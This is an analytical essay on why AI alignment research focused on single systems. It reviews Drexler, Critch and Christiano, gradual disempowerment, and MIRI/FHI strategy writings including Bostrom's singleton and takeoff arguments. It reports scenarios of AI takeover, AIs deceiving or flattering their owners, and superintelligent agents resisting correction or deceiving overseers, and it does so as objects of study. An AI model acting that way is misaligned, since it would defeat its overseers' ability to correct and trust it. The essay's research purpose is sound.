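According to Drexler, people in informal discussions of AI safety have widely assumed that one can, or even must, treat a system of rational AIs as a single agent. He gives no examples, so it is hard to tell how common the assumption was. Hoffman has a similar view, that agents with the same goals count as one agent, but it covers only agents that already agree.

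Drexler thinks the case for the assumption is extraordinarily weak, because a group can easily have inconsistent preferences even when each member's preferences are consistent. Suppose three AIs vote on plans A, B and C. The first ranks them A, B, C; the second B, C, A; and the third C, A, B. Majorities then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No utility function fits these preferences, because it would have to score A above B, B above C, and C above A.

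A defender could answer that very capable AIs would notice what they lose through such circles and agree on a common policy. They would need agreements they could enforce, and people could design the system to prevent such agreements. Drexler suggests giving AIs opposing jobs, such as proposing plans and criticizing them, and using fixed programs that can't negotiate. He also objects, more simply, that a person facing a group can talk to one member and then to its competitor, which isn't possible with a single agent.

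Counting a group of cooperating AIs as one agent makes the number of powerful AIs seem unimportant, because a million cooperating systems and one large system get the same description. It doesn't predict what that number will be, and it needn't lead to single-system research. Tomašev and colleagues expect that AIs could form group agents, as people form corporations, and that these groups could have motives that none of their members has. They see this as a reason to study and govern the group in addition to making each member safe.

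### Who else blames the maximizer

Other critics make parts of Drexler's argument, but they mostly don't blame utility theory for the neglect of groups. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) supports one of his premises, that alignment researchers have traditionally assumed advanced AI will act as an expected-utility maximizer. It objects that exact maximization is intractable and that the theory reveals little about how real AI systems behave. A researcher could accept all of this and still study one system at a time.

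The most recent complaint is close to Drexler's. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, argue that the idea of a "monolithic singularity" leads to policies against a technology that may never exist. They compare training a model on human ratings to a parent correcting a child, and think this kind of training can't scale to billions of agents. They want researchers to put as much effort into institutions for AIs as into the AIs themselves. But they blame the image of one gigantic mind and don't mention utility functions.

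Part of their evidence is that some reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, simulate debates among several points of view while working on a problem, and that encouraging these debates improves accuracy. But these debates happen inside one model. A single company could own that model, and the model could still end up with most of the power.

Critch assigns the largest share of his probability of existential catastrophe to problems other than misaligned individual systems, and accepts "structural risk" as a name for them. He doesn't say there that utility theory caused the neglect of these problems.

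Drexler's emphasis has also changed. In the essay on open agencies he traces the single-agent picture to popular culture, while in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* he blames intuitions from biology, because every intelligence we know evolved in creatures that had to survive, and so we expect AI to be a creature with its own drives. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, by a long-time reader, calls this rejection of anthropomorphism a cornerstone of his thinking. Import AI's *My agents are working. Are yours?* (2026) covered his ideas and likewise described a move from singular systems to an ecology.

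This fits his 2019 writing, which already called the rational-agent model implicitly anthropomorphic. But it makes the maximizer look more like the mathematical form of an older picture than the original cause of the focus. If so, researchers who gave up utility functions could easily have kept imagining one mind.

### A simplification or a forecast

A researcher can study one maximizer because it is the simplest case, without expecting only one to exist, just as an economist can model one shopper facing fixed prices without thinking the world contains only one shopper. Utility theory applies at least as naturally to many agents. Von Neumann and Morgenstern published their theorem in a book on games, in which each player maximizes its own utility, and economists like Hanson routinely reason about large numbers of maximizers.

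This is a good answer to the claim that the model by itself made people expect a single powerful AI. It is a weaker answer to the claim about habit, because a simplification can affect which questions people ask even when everyone knows it is a simplification. For instance, people stop seeing the fishing AIs' problem once they represent the rival fleet only as a probability. Drexler makes the general point that bad frameworks exclude possibilities.

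But economists went on to study markets with many shoppers, so the diagnosis leaves open why alignment researchers stayed with the simple case for so long. They may have stopped seeing it as a simplification, or stayed because they hadn't solved it. Drexler doesn't want them to abandon it. He calls the single-agent frame productive, and thinks studying rational agents can help people set limited tasks for AI, align its goals with human values, and understand how systems that nobody designed as agents might start to behave strategically.

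## The case that one system has to be aligned first at any takeoff speed

If alignment researchers stayed with the single-agent case because they hadn't solved it, their focus may need no special cause. This is the prerequisite view, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who deploys an AI needs it to pursue their aims, whether it is the only powerful AI or one of millions.
2. Treaties, markets and bargaining among AIs serve people only if some of the AIs involved pursue those people's aims.
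3. Neither of these facts depends on how fast AI advances or how many projects are in the lead.
4. So the problem of getting one AI to pursue the aims of one person or group arises at every takeoff speed.

Researchers call success at this problem "intent alignment", meaning that the AI is trying to do what the person or group it serves wants. If two countries let AIs negotiate how to share a river, the AIs may strike a poor bargain even when each is trying to get what its government wants. But if neither AI is trying to do that, negotiating well may not help either country.

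The premise about treaties and markets is the most open to doubt. People can buy bread from bakers who don't care about them, because the bakers want their money and the law stops them from selling unsafe bread. In principle, people could deal in the same way with AIs that don't share their aims. But this works because customers have something the baker needs and courts have more power than the baker. Both conditions may fail with AIs far more capable than the people and courts meant to restrain them. The premise therefore depends on how capable AIs become, but not on how fast that happens.

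### Why a cheap safety method helps in both worlds

Byrnes defended the prerequisite view on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, in reply to the writer who had partly stopped expecting a fast takeoff and wanted to know what to prioritize instead. Byrnes answered that alignment research was a top priority whether or not takeoff was fast, though not the only thing worth doing. He disclosed that he worked on alignment himself.

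He gave a reason for starting early that has little to do with takeoff. People are pursuing about a dozen quite different lines of research that might lead to AGI, and some may be much safer than others. If alignment researchers found out which, they could persuade people to speed up the safest and slow down the rest. They would have to do this long before any line of research came close to working, because once someone has published the code for something near AGI, nobody will be able to stop others from improving it.

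Byrnes also denied that a slow takeoff would let people wait. Developers can see their software misbehave and still not know how to fix it. Once someone found a fix, all the important developers would have to agree to use it, which could take years or decades. He thought a century-long takeoff would leave enough time, but a ten-year takeoff might do so only if somebody immediately found a solution that was simple, practically free and easy to explain.

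The questioner worried that safety would be hard to sell to large companies. If safe AI cost 10 percent more, a few young laboratories might agree to pay, but a trillion-dollar company would need heavy public pressure to do so. Byrnes replied with the idea of an "alignment tax", the extra time, money and computing power it takes to build an AI that does a task safely.

In a fast, unipolar takeoff, some projects will spend the extra time and computing power that safety requires and others won't, and people should want one that does to win the race. That is more likely if the extra amount is small. In a slow, multipolar takeoff, many competing organizations have to spend it, and they are more likely to agree if it is small. If safety takes 1 percent more training time, perhaps they will all agree. Byrnes thought the prospects were much worse if it takes a hundred times the computing power and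 three more years of tests.

This is the strongest part of his answer because it gives competition as a reason for single-system research. But companies still have to be willing to accept even a 1 percent tax, and that depends on their customers, their regulators and what their rivals do. With better alignment methods, companies give up less by cooperating, but they may still choose not to.

### Four kinds of delegation

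Andrew Critch has criticized this gap most forcefully, and Christiano replied at length in the comments on two of Critch's posts. Their exchange is easier to follow with the four kinds of delegation that Critch and Krueger distinguish.

| | One AI system | Several AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| **One person or united institution** | Single/single: a shop uses an AI to manage its stock | Single/multi: the shop uses one AI to buy goods and another to set prices |
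| **Several people or institutions** | Multi/single: rival farmers share an AI that allocates water | Multi/multi: competing banks trade through their own AIs |

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger agree with part of the prerequisite view. They expect research on single/single delegation to help people understand single/multi and multi/single delegation, and research on those two to help with multi/multi delegation.

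However, if someone makes a breakthrough in single/single delegation and several companies deploy AIs that each serve a different customer, a multi/multi world will exist immediately, and nobody will have studied how its systems interact. Critch and Krueger compare this to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, a sudden fall in the American stock market that they attribute to competing investors' trading programs.

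Critch and Krueger also give an optimistic case. Governments agreed in 1987 to ban the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage, and perhaps they could manage powerful single/single AI equally well by ordinary diplomacy. Critch and Krueger don't predict whether governments will, but they recommend working out the technical problems of multi/multi delegation beforehand, because nobody can learn from a mistake that causes human extinction.

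### Whether alignment research mainly speeds up deployment

Critch went further in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, a post from November 2020. He scored ten research areas on how helpful further contributions would be to humanity's survival. He gave 1 out of 10 to preference learning, which teaches AIs what people want, and 7 to computational social choice, the study of algorithms for making group decisions.

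The scores don't simply rise with the number of people or AIs involved. Interpretability, which tries to make an AI's reasoning understandable to people, got 8 even though he classed it as single/single. He gave low scores to work he expected companies to do anyway for commercial reasons. Training several AIs together by trial and error got only 2, because he expected companies to use it mainly to deploy fleets of fast-moving machines.

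Critch also thought that progress in alignment would lead companies to release powerful AI sooner, leaving less time to negotiate treaties about its use. He explained this using the example of research on robustness, which aims to keep AIs reliable when conditions change. If companies release a product as soon as it is reliable enough, better robustness research leads them to release it earlier without making it any safer at release.

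Christiano replied that companies weigh reliability against other qualities. Suppose a company releases an AI once its scores for reliability and speed add up to 10. Reliability is now 2, and speed is 4 and rises by 1 a year, so the company releases the AI in four years with a reliability of 2. If research raises reliability to 4 today, the company releases it in two years with a reliability of 4. The research makes the product safer but gives society two fewer years to prepare. Critch answered that reliability matters so much more than other qualities that he could treat it as the only factor.

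Christiano then restated the ordinary argument for alignment and asked where Critch thought it failed. The argument is that AIs may end up trying to do things nobody wants, which could be very bad if they are much more competent than people. This would be less likely if developers had better control over what their AIs try to do. The argument doesn't refer to takeoff at any step.

Critch replied that giving everyone an AI that serves them increases each person's agency but doesn't automatically make society healthier. He wanted AIs that fit into society from the start by being transparent and visibly fair to people other than their users.

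Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who summarized the post for his *Alignment Newsletter*, thought he and Critch mainly disagreed about which risks were larger. Shah had estimated a 10 percent risk of existential catastrophe from failures of intent alignment if nobody made a special effort to prevent it. He was much more optimistic than Critch that ordinary governance would handle the other risks.

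### The Production Web

In March 2021, Critch published concrete stories of catastrophe in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. In the main one, the Production Web, firms automate their management to keep up with rivals and end up trading mainly with each other. Within a few years they replace nearly all their workers, who receive generous retirement packages.

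Goods become very cheap. The firms stop using ordinary banks because banks are too slow, so regulators can no longer track their transactions. The firms are hard to sue because they give consumers so much at such low prices. Even their own boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely keeping them content. By the time everyone agrees that something has gone wrong, people depend on the firms' facilities and can't shut them down. The firms gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen until nobody can survive.

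Critch calls this pattern a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning one that tends to continue to completion no matter which agents carry out the steps. He compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person gets distracted, the others keep going and that person catches up. Preventing the Production Web might therefore require weaker competitive pressure as well as AIs that strongly prefer human survival, and Critch calls both "arguably necessary".

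### Who gets the profits

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, replied that the AIs in these stories fail to serve their owners, which is the usual alignment problem. She did think that having many AIs could raise additional technical problems. AIs serving different people might get stuck in outcomes that are worse for all of them, and safe AIs might have to compete with unsafe ones already in use. But she thought people who had solved single/single alignment could plausibly ask their AIs to design better ways of cooperating.

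Christiano asked what happened to the profits. Competition explains why automated firms produce and save a great deal, but not what anyone does with the profits. A firm whose AIs served its shareholders could automate just as quickly, join the same trading network and still spend its profits as they wished. When food and oxygen ran short, its AIs would work as hard to secure them as they had worked to secure electricity.

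Critch answered that the boards would have given up control a little at a time. Regular meetings with the board keep an automated chief executive close to what the board wants, but they also slow the company down. So the board tells the chief executive to hold fewer meetings, even if it warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less well. Every board wishes the others would stop, but none manages to arrange this, partly because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors.

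Christiano thought this chief executive was plainly misaligned, because an AI that keeps its owners content while knowingly leading them towards their deaths is a central example of what alignment research should prevent. Critch thought of alignment as a matter of degree, and worried that people would round "very nearly aligned" up to "aligned". His 2020 post illustrates the worry by calculating that each of a million independent operations must be about 99.99994 percent safe for there to be a 55 percent chance that all of them go safely.

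Another commenter suggested that the real disagreement was over how hard the meetings would be. If a small team could correct the AI in a couple of days, it would be only slightly misaligned, and people could stay safe by keeping watch and limiting competition. If correcting it took nearly as much human effort as training it, the underlying problem would be alignment.

Christiano also doubted that competition would quickly erode human values. He imagined a world that saves 99 percent of its income and a person who saves only 95 percent. He estimated that this person's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the saving rate, the loss is smaller, because 10,000^(0.95/0.99) is about 6,900, which leaves the person with 69 percent of their original share. Either way, someone who spends five times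 as much of their income as everyone else ends up thousands of times richer. People could afford to keep the Earth habitable, provided their AIs really did invest on their behalf.

Critch replied that the parts of rival societies devoted to production might learn to cooperate better than the societies themselves. Christiano asked why an American manufacturer would share its methods with a Chinese competitor instead of profiting from them. Critch suggested that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less. That explains an ordinary business deal, but not how both companies come to abandon their owners. Christiano's argument is stronger for the Production Web as Critch described it.

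Critch's other main story, the Flash War, is harder to dismiss. Two countries build systems that detect an attack and retaliate automatically, each hoping to deter the other. One system malfunctions and starts a war that kills everyone. A commenter proposed a version in which both countries' AIs sincerely try to help but bargain badly, and persuade their leaders to make threats that neither side can withdraw. Carl Shulman, a researcher, doubted that leaders would irreversibly hand such decisions to systems that incompetent. The commenter thought leaders might, if the AIs had done well at everything else.

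Shulman thought good single/single alignment would eliminate most of the risk. He reasoned that a few governments control most of the world's economic and military power, and that honest AI advisers would tell their leaders that the present course would kill them too. The leaders would then have the motive and the means to force a slowdown. Critch estimated at least a 10 percent chance that rival cultures would gradually give up control of their technology this century until humanity died out, and at most about a 3 percent chance of a takeover by a single power.

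### Where the next researcher should go

Critch's advice was for newcomers, and he didn't want existing alignment researchers to change fields unless they felt drawn to multi/multi problems. Technology companies badly want their AIs to do as they are told and will pay people to work on it, but few people are paid to work out how automated companies and countries could restrain one another. He also agreed that, for any given release date, better alignment is good.

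Christiano didn't think companies' own efforts would be enough. He expected many customers to be satisfied with misaligned AIs that appear to do well and pass every audit a human can understand. So few people were working on the problem that each newcomer made a large proportional difference. Research fields are also hard to expand quickly, and he thought AI progress might be quite fast.

Shah compared the Production Web with a similar story that Christiano published the following month. He found that each story depends on a failure of coordination and a failure of intent alignment, and becomes much less plausible if either is removed. His best guess was that an additional technical researcher would do more good by working on intent alignment. But he thought this mattered little compared with which topic the researcher found more interesting.

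### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a more developed version of the claim that aligning each system isn't enough. Its co-authors include Krueger, who wrote *ARCHES* with Critch. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions can't function without human work. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour make up about 60 percent of output.

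A government that lives on oil revenue needs its people less. It can buy the loyalty of its army and elite without taxing everyone else, so it has less reason to listen to the public. If AIs came to do most work, including that of soldiers and officials, any government could end up in this position. Companies and governments would each have their own reasons to replace people, and those that refused would fall behind.

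Repairing one institution can weaken another. For example, if the state taxes AI companies and gives the money to citizens, the citizens depend on a state that no longer depends on them. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that all this could happen without a sudden jump in capability or any AIs conspiring, even if each AI does its assigned job successfully. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that gradual accounts like this one assume uninterrupted AI progress.

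The most detailed reply is a set of rough notes called *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. The writer accepts that people may stop earning wages but points out that some of them will still own the capital and receive the income from it. If AIs earn money, governments can tax it. For example, if AIs earned 80 percent of all income and the state taxed half of that and gave it to citizens, people would still receive 60 percent of all income.

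The critic mainly argues that the convincing versions of the scenario either rely on misaligned AIs or leave a small group of people with all the power. That group might include a few dozen political leaders and company executives. Aligned AIs could truthfully warn them that they were losing power, and the group would be small enough to make a deal. The critic guessed that everyone losing power even though alignment had been solved was about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

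The same writer then wrote the strongest version of the scenario they could and found it more convincing than expected. In it, about twenty leading AI companies and several blocs of countries compete. Many customers prefer an AI that flatters them and plays down distant dangers, so companies sell more and more AIs like that. People who insist on hearing the truth lose influence to those who don't.

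Whether these AIs count as aligned depends on the definition, as one defender of the paper pointed out. "Aligned" commonly means doing what developers want without doing anything egregiously bad, and these AIs may meet that standard. They don't do what humanity would want after careful reflection. If alignment requires that, solving it would prevent gradual disempowerment almost by definition, but few alignment researchers are attempting anything so ambitious.

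Honest advice may not be enough either. Another defender imagined an aligned AI that offers to build its owner a successor with only a 90 percent chance of being aligned. An owner who is losing to competitors might accept. After ten such offers are accepted, the chance that every successor was aligned is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. Others pointed to climate change, where governments have had clear scientific advice for decades and still haven't done enough. Shulman had argued that avoiding imminent extinction would be more like avoiding nuclear war, because leaders would be protecting their own lives. His argument is weaker if power is lost so gradually that no leader ever faces imminent danger.

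### Necessary, sufficient and first in order

Intent alignment is necessary if a world with very capable AIs can't go well without it. The numbered argument supports this well, at least where AIs are capable enough to escape human laws and markets. Critch mostly accepts it. People could also avoid the problem by not building such AIs, and Critch and Krueger ask why anyone would want AI that humanity couldn't stop when other kinds could be highly beneficial.

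Christiano and Shulman didn't claim that aligning one system would guarantee a good outcome. Christiano agreed that an aligned AI wouldn't automatically succeed at bargaining. Shulman allowed that the United States and China might wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, even with aligned AI advisers, though he thought they probably wouldn't.

The claim that alignment comes first in order is harder to assess. *the risk of gradual disempowerment from ai* divides the future into a Phase 1, in which people have to solve alignment and prevent catastrophic misuse, and a Phase 2, which they reach only if they succeed. This seems a reasonable guess about the order in which the dangers arrive, but it doesn't follow that people should work on them in that order, because they may have to start preparing for the later dangers before they have dealt with the earlier ones.

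Postponing the later problems makes sense if aligned AIs can solve them, as Kosoy and Christiano thought they might. Critch called this a terrible idea for questions of social choice, because people who hadn't studied those questions themselves couldn't check the AIs' answers. Shulman was sceptical of technical research on groups of AIs, and thought the more important coordination problems would arise earlier, among the humans developing AI. If he was right, some coordination has to come before alignment is finished.

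Even if alignment is necessary, that doesn't settle how much effort it should get. Suppose a good future requires both solving alignment, with probability *a*, and then coordinating well enough, with probability *c*. The chance of a good future is *a* × *c*. If *a* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.8, raising *a* by 0.1 adds 0.08 to that chance, while raising *c* by 0.1 adds 0.05. If the two values are swapped, improving coordination helps more.

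Critch and Christiano also disagreed about how alignment research affects *c*. If aligned advisers help people coordinate, research that raises *a* from 0.5 to 0.6 might also raise *c* from 0.8 to 0.9, which would increase the chance of a good future from 40 to 54 percent. If the research instead brings powerful AI to market before treaties are ready, *c* might fall to 0.65, and the chance would drop to 39 percent even with *a* at 0.6.

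The prerequisite view has the same difficulty explaining the history. Critch considers cooperation among automated companies and countries arguably necessary too, yet in 2021 he expected safety researchers to neglect multi/multi delegation for at least another three to five years. Explaining why one necessary problem got most of the attention also requires some account of what researchers believed or were able to work on. They may have thought that alignment was harder, that governments would handle the rest, or that they knew how to begin on alignment. Christiano's reasons for working on alignment early included the possibility of fast AI progress, which needn't be local. Takeoff speed can therefore affect how much effort someone puts into a problem that exists at every speed.

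## Reasons given in early MIRI and FHI strategy writings

In their strategy writings between 2005 and 2017, researchers at MIRI and FHI often explained why a single AI system deserved so much attention. Some relied heavily on the expectation of a fast local takeoff. Others gave reasons that would apply at any takeoff speed, including practical ones about money, recruitment and which problems they knew how to start on.

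### Why someone might want a singleton

In his 2005 note on singletons, Bostrom gave a reason unrelated to takeoff for wanting a single power at the top of the world. He thought that many independent powers might be unable to solve certain coordination problems, in which all would gain from restraint but each is tempted not to hold back. Arms races are one example, and they are costly even without a war. Another is a race to colonize space that uses up resources everyone could have shared. A model of Hanson's predicts that this race will happen unless a singleton prevents it.

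A singleton could also stop a state or small elite from gaining a decisive technological lead and using it against everyone else. Finally, it could deliberately change which traits succeed in evolution. Competition otherwise favours whoever spreads fastest, even if this leads to a world nobody would have chosen.

Bostrom also warned that if a singleton goes bad, its whole civilization goes bad with it. A badly run state may lose people to its neighbours, copy their reforms or fall to an invasion, but a singleton has no neighbours. He still thought a singleton would probably form eventually, a forecast that doesn't depend on a fast local takeoff. His first piece of evidence was the long historical trend from hunter-gatherer bands to nation states and international institutions.

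The note gives no advice about AI research, but someone who accepted its argument might prefer building one benevolent superintelligence to managing many competing ones. Yudkowsky also favoured a singleton. The focus on single systems could therefore have come partly from a view about which outcome would be best, and not only from a forecast about takeoff.

### The first AI to cross a threshold

Yudkowsky explained his strategy most fully in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a book chapter published in 2008. A draft from two years earlier (Yudkowsky 2006) shows what he thought before his debate with Hanson.

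Yudkowsky classified strategies by how many people have to cooperate. A unanimous strategy fails if anyone defects. A majoritarian strategy needs most of a large group, such as a legislature, to cooperate. A local strategy needs only one concentrated effort with enough talent and money.

Which strategy can work depends on what a single AI can do. If no single AI can cause a global catastrophe, and a majority of "Friendly" AIs (AIs designed to stay benevolent) can protect people from the rest, then a majoritarian strategy is enough. Researchers could copy each other's successes, and governments could penalize those whose AIs do damage. But if the first AI to cross some threshold can either destroy humanity or stop any later hostile AI, the outcome depends mainly on how that AI was made. Yudkowsky called this a first-mover effect.

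A fast takeoff is only one way to get such an effect. Yudkowsky also imagined two AIs in a close race. One works out how proteins fold three days before the other and builds nanotechnology six hours ahead, which might be enough time to sabotage its rival. The winner ends up with everything, even though neither AI had outgrown the rest of the world when the race began.

He did expect sharp jumps in intelligence, calling them the "dominant probability", and he concluded that the first AI must be Friendly. But he also gave reasons that would appeal to someone who thought such jumps unlikely. A plan made for slow-growing AIs could fail disastrously if one grew fast, whereas an AI that stays Friendly under extreme conditions should also stay Friendly under milder ones. He also wanted designers to assume that their AI would have unlimited power, because a design that would hurt people in that case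 is wrong even if the AI never gets that power.

Another reason was practical. Yudkowsky thought raising a hundred million dollars would be hard, but vastly easier than changing global politics.

The chapter partly supports the claim that expectations of a fast local takeoff caused the focus on single systems. Yudkowsky said that if no sharp jumps occurred, it should be possible to switch from relying on one Friendly AI to making most AIs Friendly. Whether one Friendly AI would be enough, and how much laws and other laboratories mattered, therefore depended on takeoff. But both strategies require someone to learn how to make an AI Friendly, so the need for that work didn't depend on takeoff.

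A weakness of Yudkowsky's argument about extreme and milder conditions is that it treats a slow takeoff as an easier version of the same problem, when a world of many AIs may have problems that a lone AI doesn't. The two AIs in the earlier example could overfish the lake even if each were perfectly Friendly to its owner.

### From intelligence explosion to technical research

MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, published its next overview in 2010. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues wrote that the institute aimed to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion, the rapid growth in machine intelligence that follows once machines can improve themselves. They considered a treaty restricting AI but thought governments would struggle to enforce it, so they favored technical work on Friendly AI.

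Early MIRI and FHI writers did not always make clear how rapid an explosion they had in mind. In *The Intelligence Explosion*, Salamon and Bostrom (2011) wrote only that AI comparable to humans would lead "fairly rapidly" to AI far beyond them. Anna Salamon worked at the Singularity Institute and Bostrom at FHI, so the two institutions shared this view.

In 2012, Salamon and Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's director, published a longer paper, *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*. They argued that machine minds would have advantages over human ones because people can run them on more hardware, edit them and copy them. They also argued that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to protect itself and acquire resources, and that humans would eventually be unable to negotiate with such machines, just as chimpanzees can't negotiate with humans.

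Muehlhauser and Salamon discussed groups of AIs, but mostly groups that behave like a single AI, such as a "copy clan", a set of copies with shared goals. A person whose salary rises a hundredfold can't work a hundred times as many hours in a day, but a copy clan whose income rises that much can do roughly that by running more copies. It also avoids many of the disagreements that slow down human organizations. If it invests its gains in better AI, a small initial lead can grow. This route to local takeoff involves thousands of AIs, but someone who finds it convincing will still care mainly about the AIs' shared goal.

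Belief in an intelligence explosion was compatible with several kinds of work, however. *AI Risk and Opportunity*, a strategy series that Muehlhauser began in 2012, lists forming a team to build Friendly AI as only one option. Others include raising awareness of the dangers, finding ways to confine AIs, and speeding up safer technologies relative to more dangerous ones.

A conversation from October 2013 shows part of what else narrowed the list. In the transcript (MIRI 2014), Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky explained their plans to three sceptical visitors, Holden Karnofsky, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei. Yudkowsky said that civilization didn't seem to be dealing with the problem, so MIRI should simply deal with it itself. He also worried about self-modifying systems, in which any change to the code might permanently distort the AI's purpose.

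Muehlhauser agreed with the policy but said his reasons were somewhat different, and none of those he listed was about takeoff speed. He had moved from favouring strategy research to favouring technical research at the start of 2013. He thought nobody else would make the technical progress, and he expected some strategic insights to come only from trying to build safe systems. Technical work also attracted very able people more easily and got more attention from academics. Other groups, including FHI, had taken over much of the strategy research.

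In *Why we need friendly AI* (2014), a short article for a philosophy magazine, Muehlhauser and Bostrom described a sudden loss of human control as something that makes the risk worse, not as its basis. They gave two possible causes, recursive self-improvement and a "computing overhang". An overhang arises if hardware keeps getting cheaper before anyone works out the software for general intelligence. Once someone does, there is already enough cheap hardware to run a great many copies.

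### How *Superintelligence* gets from speed to a singleton

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) makes the most careful case for expecting one AI to end up in charge. It starts with a simple model of how fast an AI improves:

rate of improvement = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to turn that effort into progress. Human researchers supply most of the effort until what Bostrom calls the crossover point, after which the system does.

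If the effort then grows in proportion to the system's intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If progress also gets easier, growth is faster than exponential. But if recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the two increases cancel out and intelligence grows by the same amount each year. The forecast therefore depends on recalcitrance, which nobody had measured for systems of this kind. Bostrom thought a slow takeoff was improbable and wrote that "if and when a takeoff occurs, it will likely be explosive".

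Next he asked how far ahead the leading project would be. In past technological races, the leader has typically been a few months to a few years ahead. The Soviet Union, for example, tested its first atomic bomb about four years after the United States. If a takeoff lasts days or weeks, the leader will almost certainly finish before anyone else starts, but if it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time.

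For takeoffs of moderate speed, the result depends on details such as how long the takeoff lasts. A six-month lead that would be decisive in a one-year takeoff may give little advantage in a four-year one. Suppose the leader needs nine months to get from human level to the crossover point and three more to reach strong superintelligence, and its closest rival is six months behind. The leader finishes in month 12, three months before the rival reaches the crossover point. If everything except the six-month gap takes four times as long, the leader reaches the crossover point in month 36 and finishes in month 48, but the rival passes the crossover point in month 42, six months before the leader finishes.

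A decisive strategic advantage still doesn't guarantee a singleton, because whoever has it might not use it. The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years and didn't take over the world. Bostrom thought human groups hold back for reasons that might not restrain an AI. People dislike gambling with what they already have, follow moral rules even when they lose something by it, aren't sure how strong they are, and disagree among themselves. An AI that simply maximizes an unlimited goal would have fewer reasons to hold back, and better ways to win without losing much.

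This step relies on takeoff speed to explain how one AI could get far ahead, and on the maximizer model of its goals to explain why it would use that lead to take control. The book therefore doesn't clearly support one diagnosis over the other.

Bostrom then wrote that once a superintelligence can form a singleton, what happens next "would depend on the superintelligence's motivations". Most of his discussion of safety is about how to limit what one such system can do or shape its goals. Adamczewski found that several of the main steps in his argument up to this point need a sudden jump.

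### What Bostrom expected from many AIs

One of the fifteen chapters in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is about what would happen if no AI gained a decisive advantage and several powerful ones competed. Bostrom wrote it because some people hoped that AIs would keep each other in check, which might make it less necessary to control each one, and because a world of competing AIs might come about even if nobody aimed for it.

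He compared human workers to horses. Carriages and ploughs made horses more useful for a long time, but then cars and tractors replaced them. The United States had about 26 million horses in 1915 and 2 million by the early 1950s. If machines become cheaper than people at nearly every job, wages could fall below what a person needs to live. People who owned land or shares could still become very rich because the economy would be growing so fast.

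That wealth might not last, because digital minds can copy themselves in minutes and their numbers could grow until each earned only enough to pay for its own hardware. Bostrom discussed emulations, which are computer simulations of particular human brains, as workers in such an economy. An employer might copy a rested, enthusiastic worker each morning and delete the copy in the evening. If consciousness turned out to be inefficient, competition might eliminate it, leaving what he called "a Disneyland without children", a world full of economic activity with nobody to enjoy it.

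Bostrom also doubted that the competition would last. A later breakthrough could give somebody a decisive advantage, even if nobody had gained one the first time. Groups of identical copies might work together so smoothly that they outgrew everyone else. The remaining powers might also unite by treaty, if they could enforce one. He concluded that such a competitive society would not necessarily be attractive or long-lasting.

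Bostrom considers outcomes with many AIs in this chapter, which rules out the simple version of the takeoff diagnosis in which belief in foom kept him from thinking about them at all. He also gives reasons for expecting a singleton that don't depend on foom. But he treats outcomes with many AIs mainly as something for economists to forecast, and doesn't turn them into technical problems as he does with the control of one system. A researcher looking for something to work on would therefore have found much more in the rest of the book. His reasons for expecting a singleton also don't establish that any one AI's goals would be decisive, because a treaty between many powers could create a singleton too.

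### Preparing for a takeoff that probably won't happen

Soon after the book appeared, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord at FHI gave a reason to prepare for a fast takeoff even if a slow one is more likely. In *Strategic considerations about different speeds of AI takeoff* (August 2014), they argued that a slow takeoff would probably go better. Researchers could see what kind of AI they were dealing with. The danger would also become obvious to the public, which might bring in hundreds of times as much safety work as before. Several powers would also be more likely to survive the transition, so a fault in one AI would matter less.

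Today's work is less valuable in a slow takeoff because of all that future help. In a fast takeoff, most of the safety work that ever gets done will have been done beforehand. Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore advised aiming present safety research at fast takeoff.

This is the argument from the Hanson discussion, where preparing for foom was better at any probability above about 9 percent if a slow takeoff would later attract ten times as much funding. If a slow takeoff would attract *k* times as much work, the threshold is 1/(*k* + 1), so a hundred times as much work lowers it to about 1 percent. But the threshold also depends on how quickly extra work loses value as the total grows. If that value falls only with the square root of the total, a hundredfold difference gives a threshold of about 9 percent again.

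It is hard to infer a researcher's forecast from their research. Someone who gives fast takeoff a 10 percent chance and someone who gives it 80 percent could choose the same project for the same reason. A paper might assume that a single AI will leap ahead because its author expects that to happen, or because its author thinks others will neglect that case. The takeoff explanation still holds in a weaker form, which is that people focused on single systems because they took fast local takeoff seriously, whether or not they expected it.

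Even that weaker form does not by itself explain the focus on single systems. Cotton-Barratt and Ord give a reason to prepare for fast takeoffs, but one could prepare by studying how governments should monitor the leading laboratories. Their note also came too late to explain why MIRI first chose its problems, although Yudkowsky's preference for designs that survive the worst case had a similar effect years earlier.

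### MIRI's research agenda

In December 2014, MIRI turned its concerns into a list of technical problems. In *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) asked how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, how to specify good goals, and how to ensure that the agent lets its programmers correct it. They began with Omohundro's argument about goals and resources, and added that a superintelligent agent would have reason to deceive anyone who tried to interfere.

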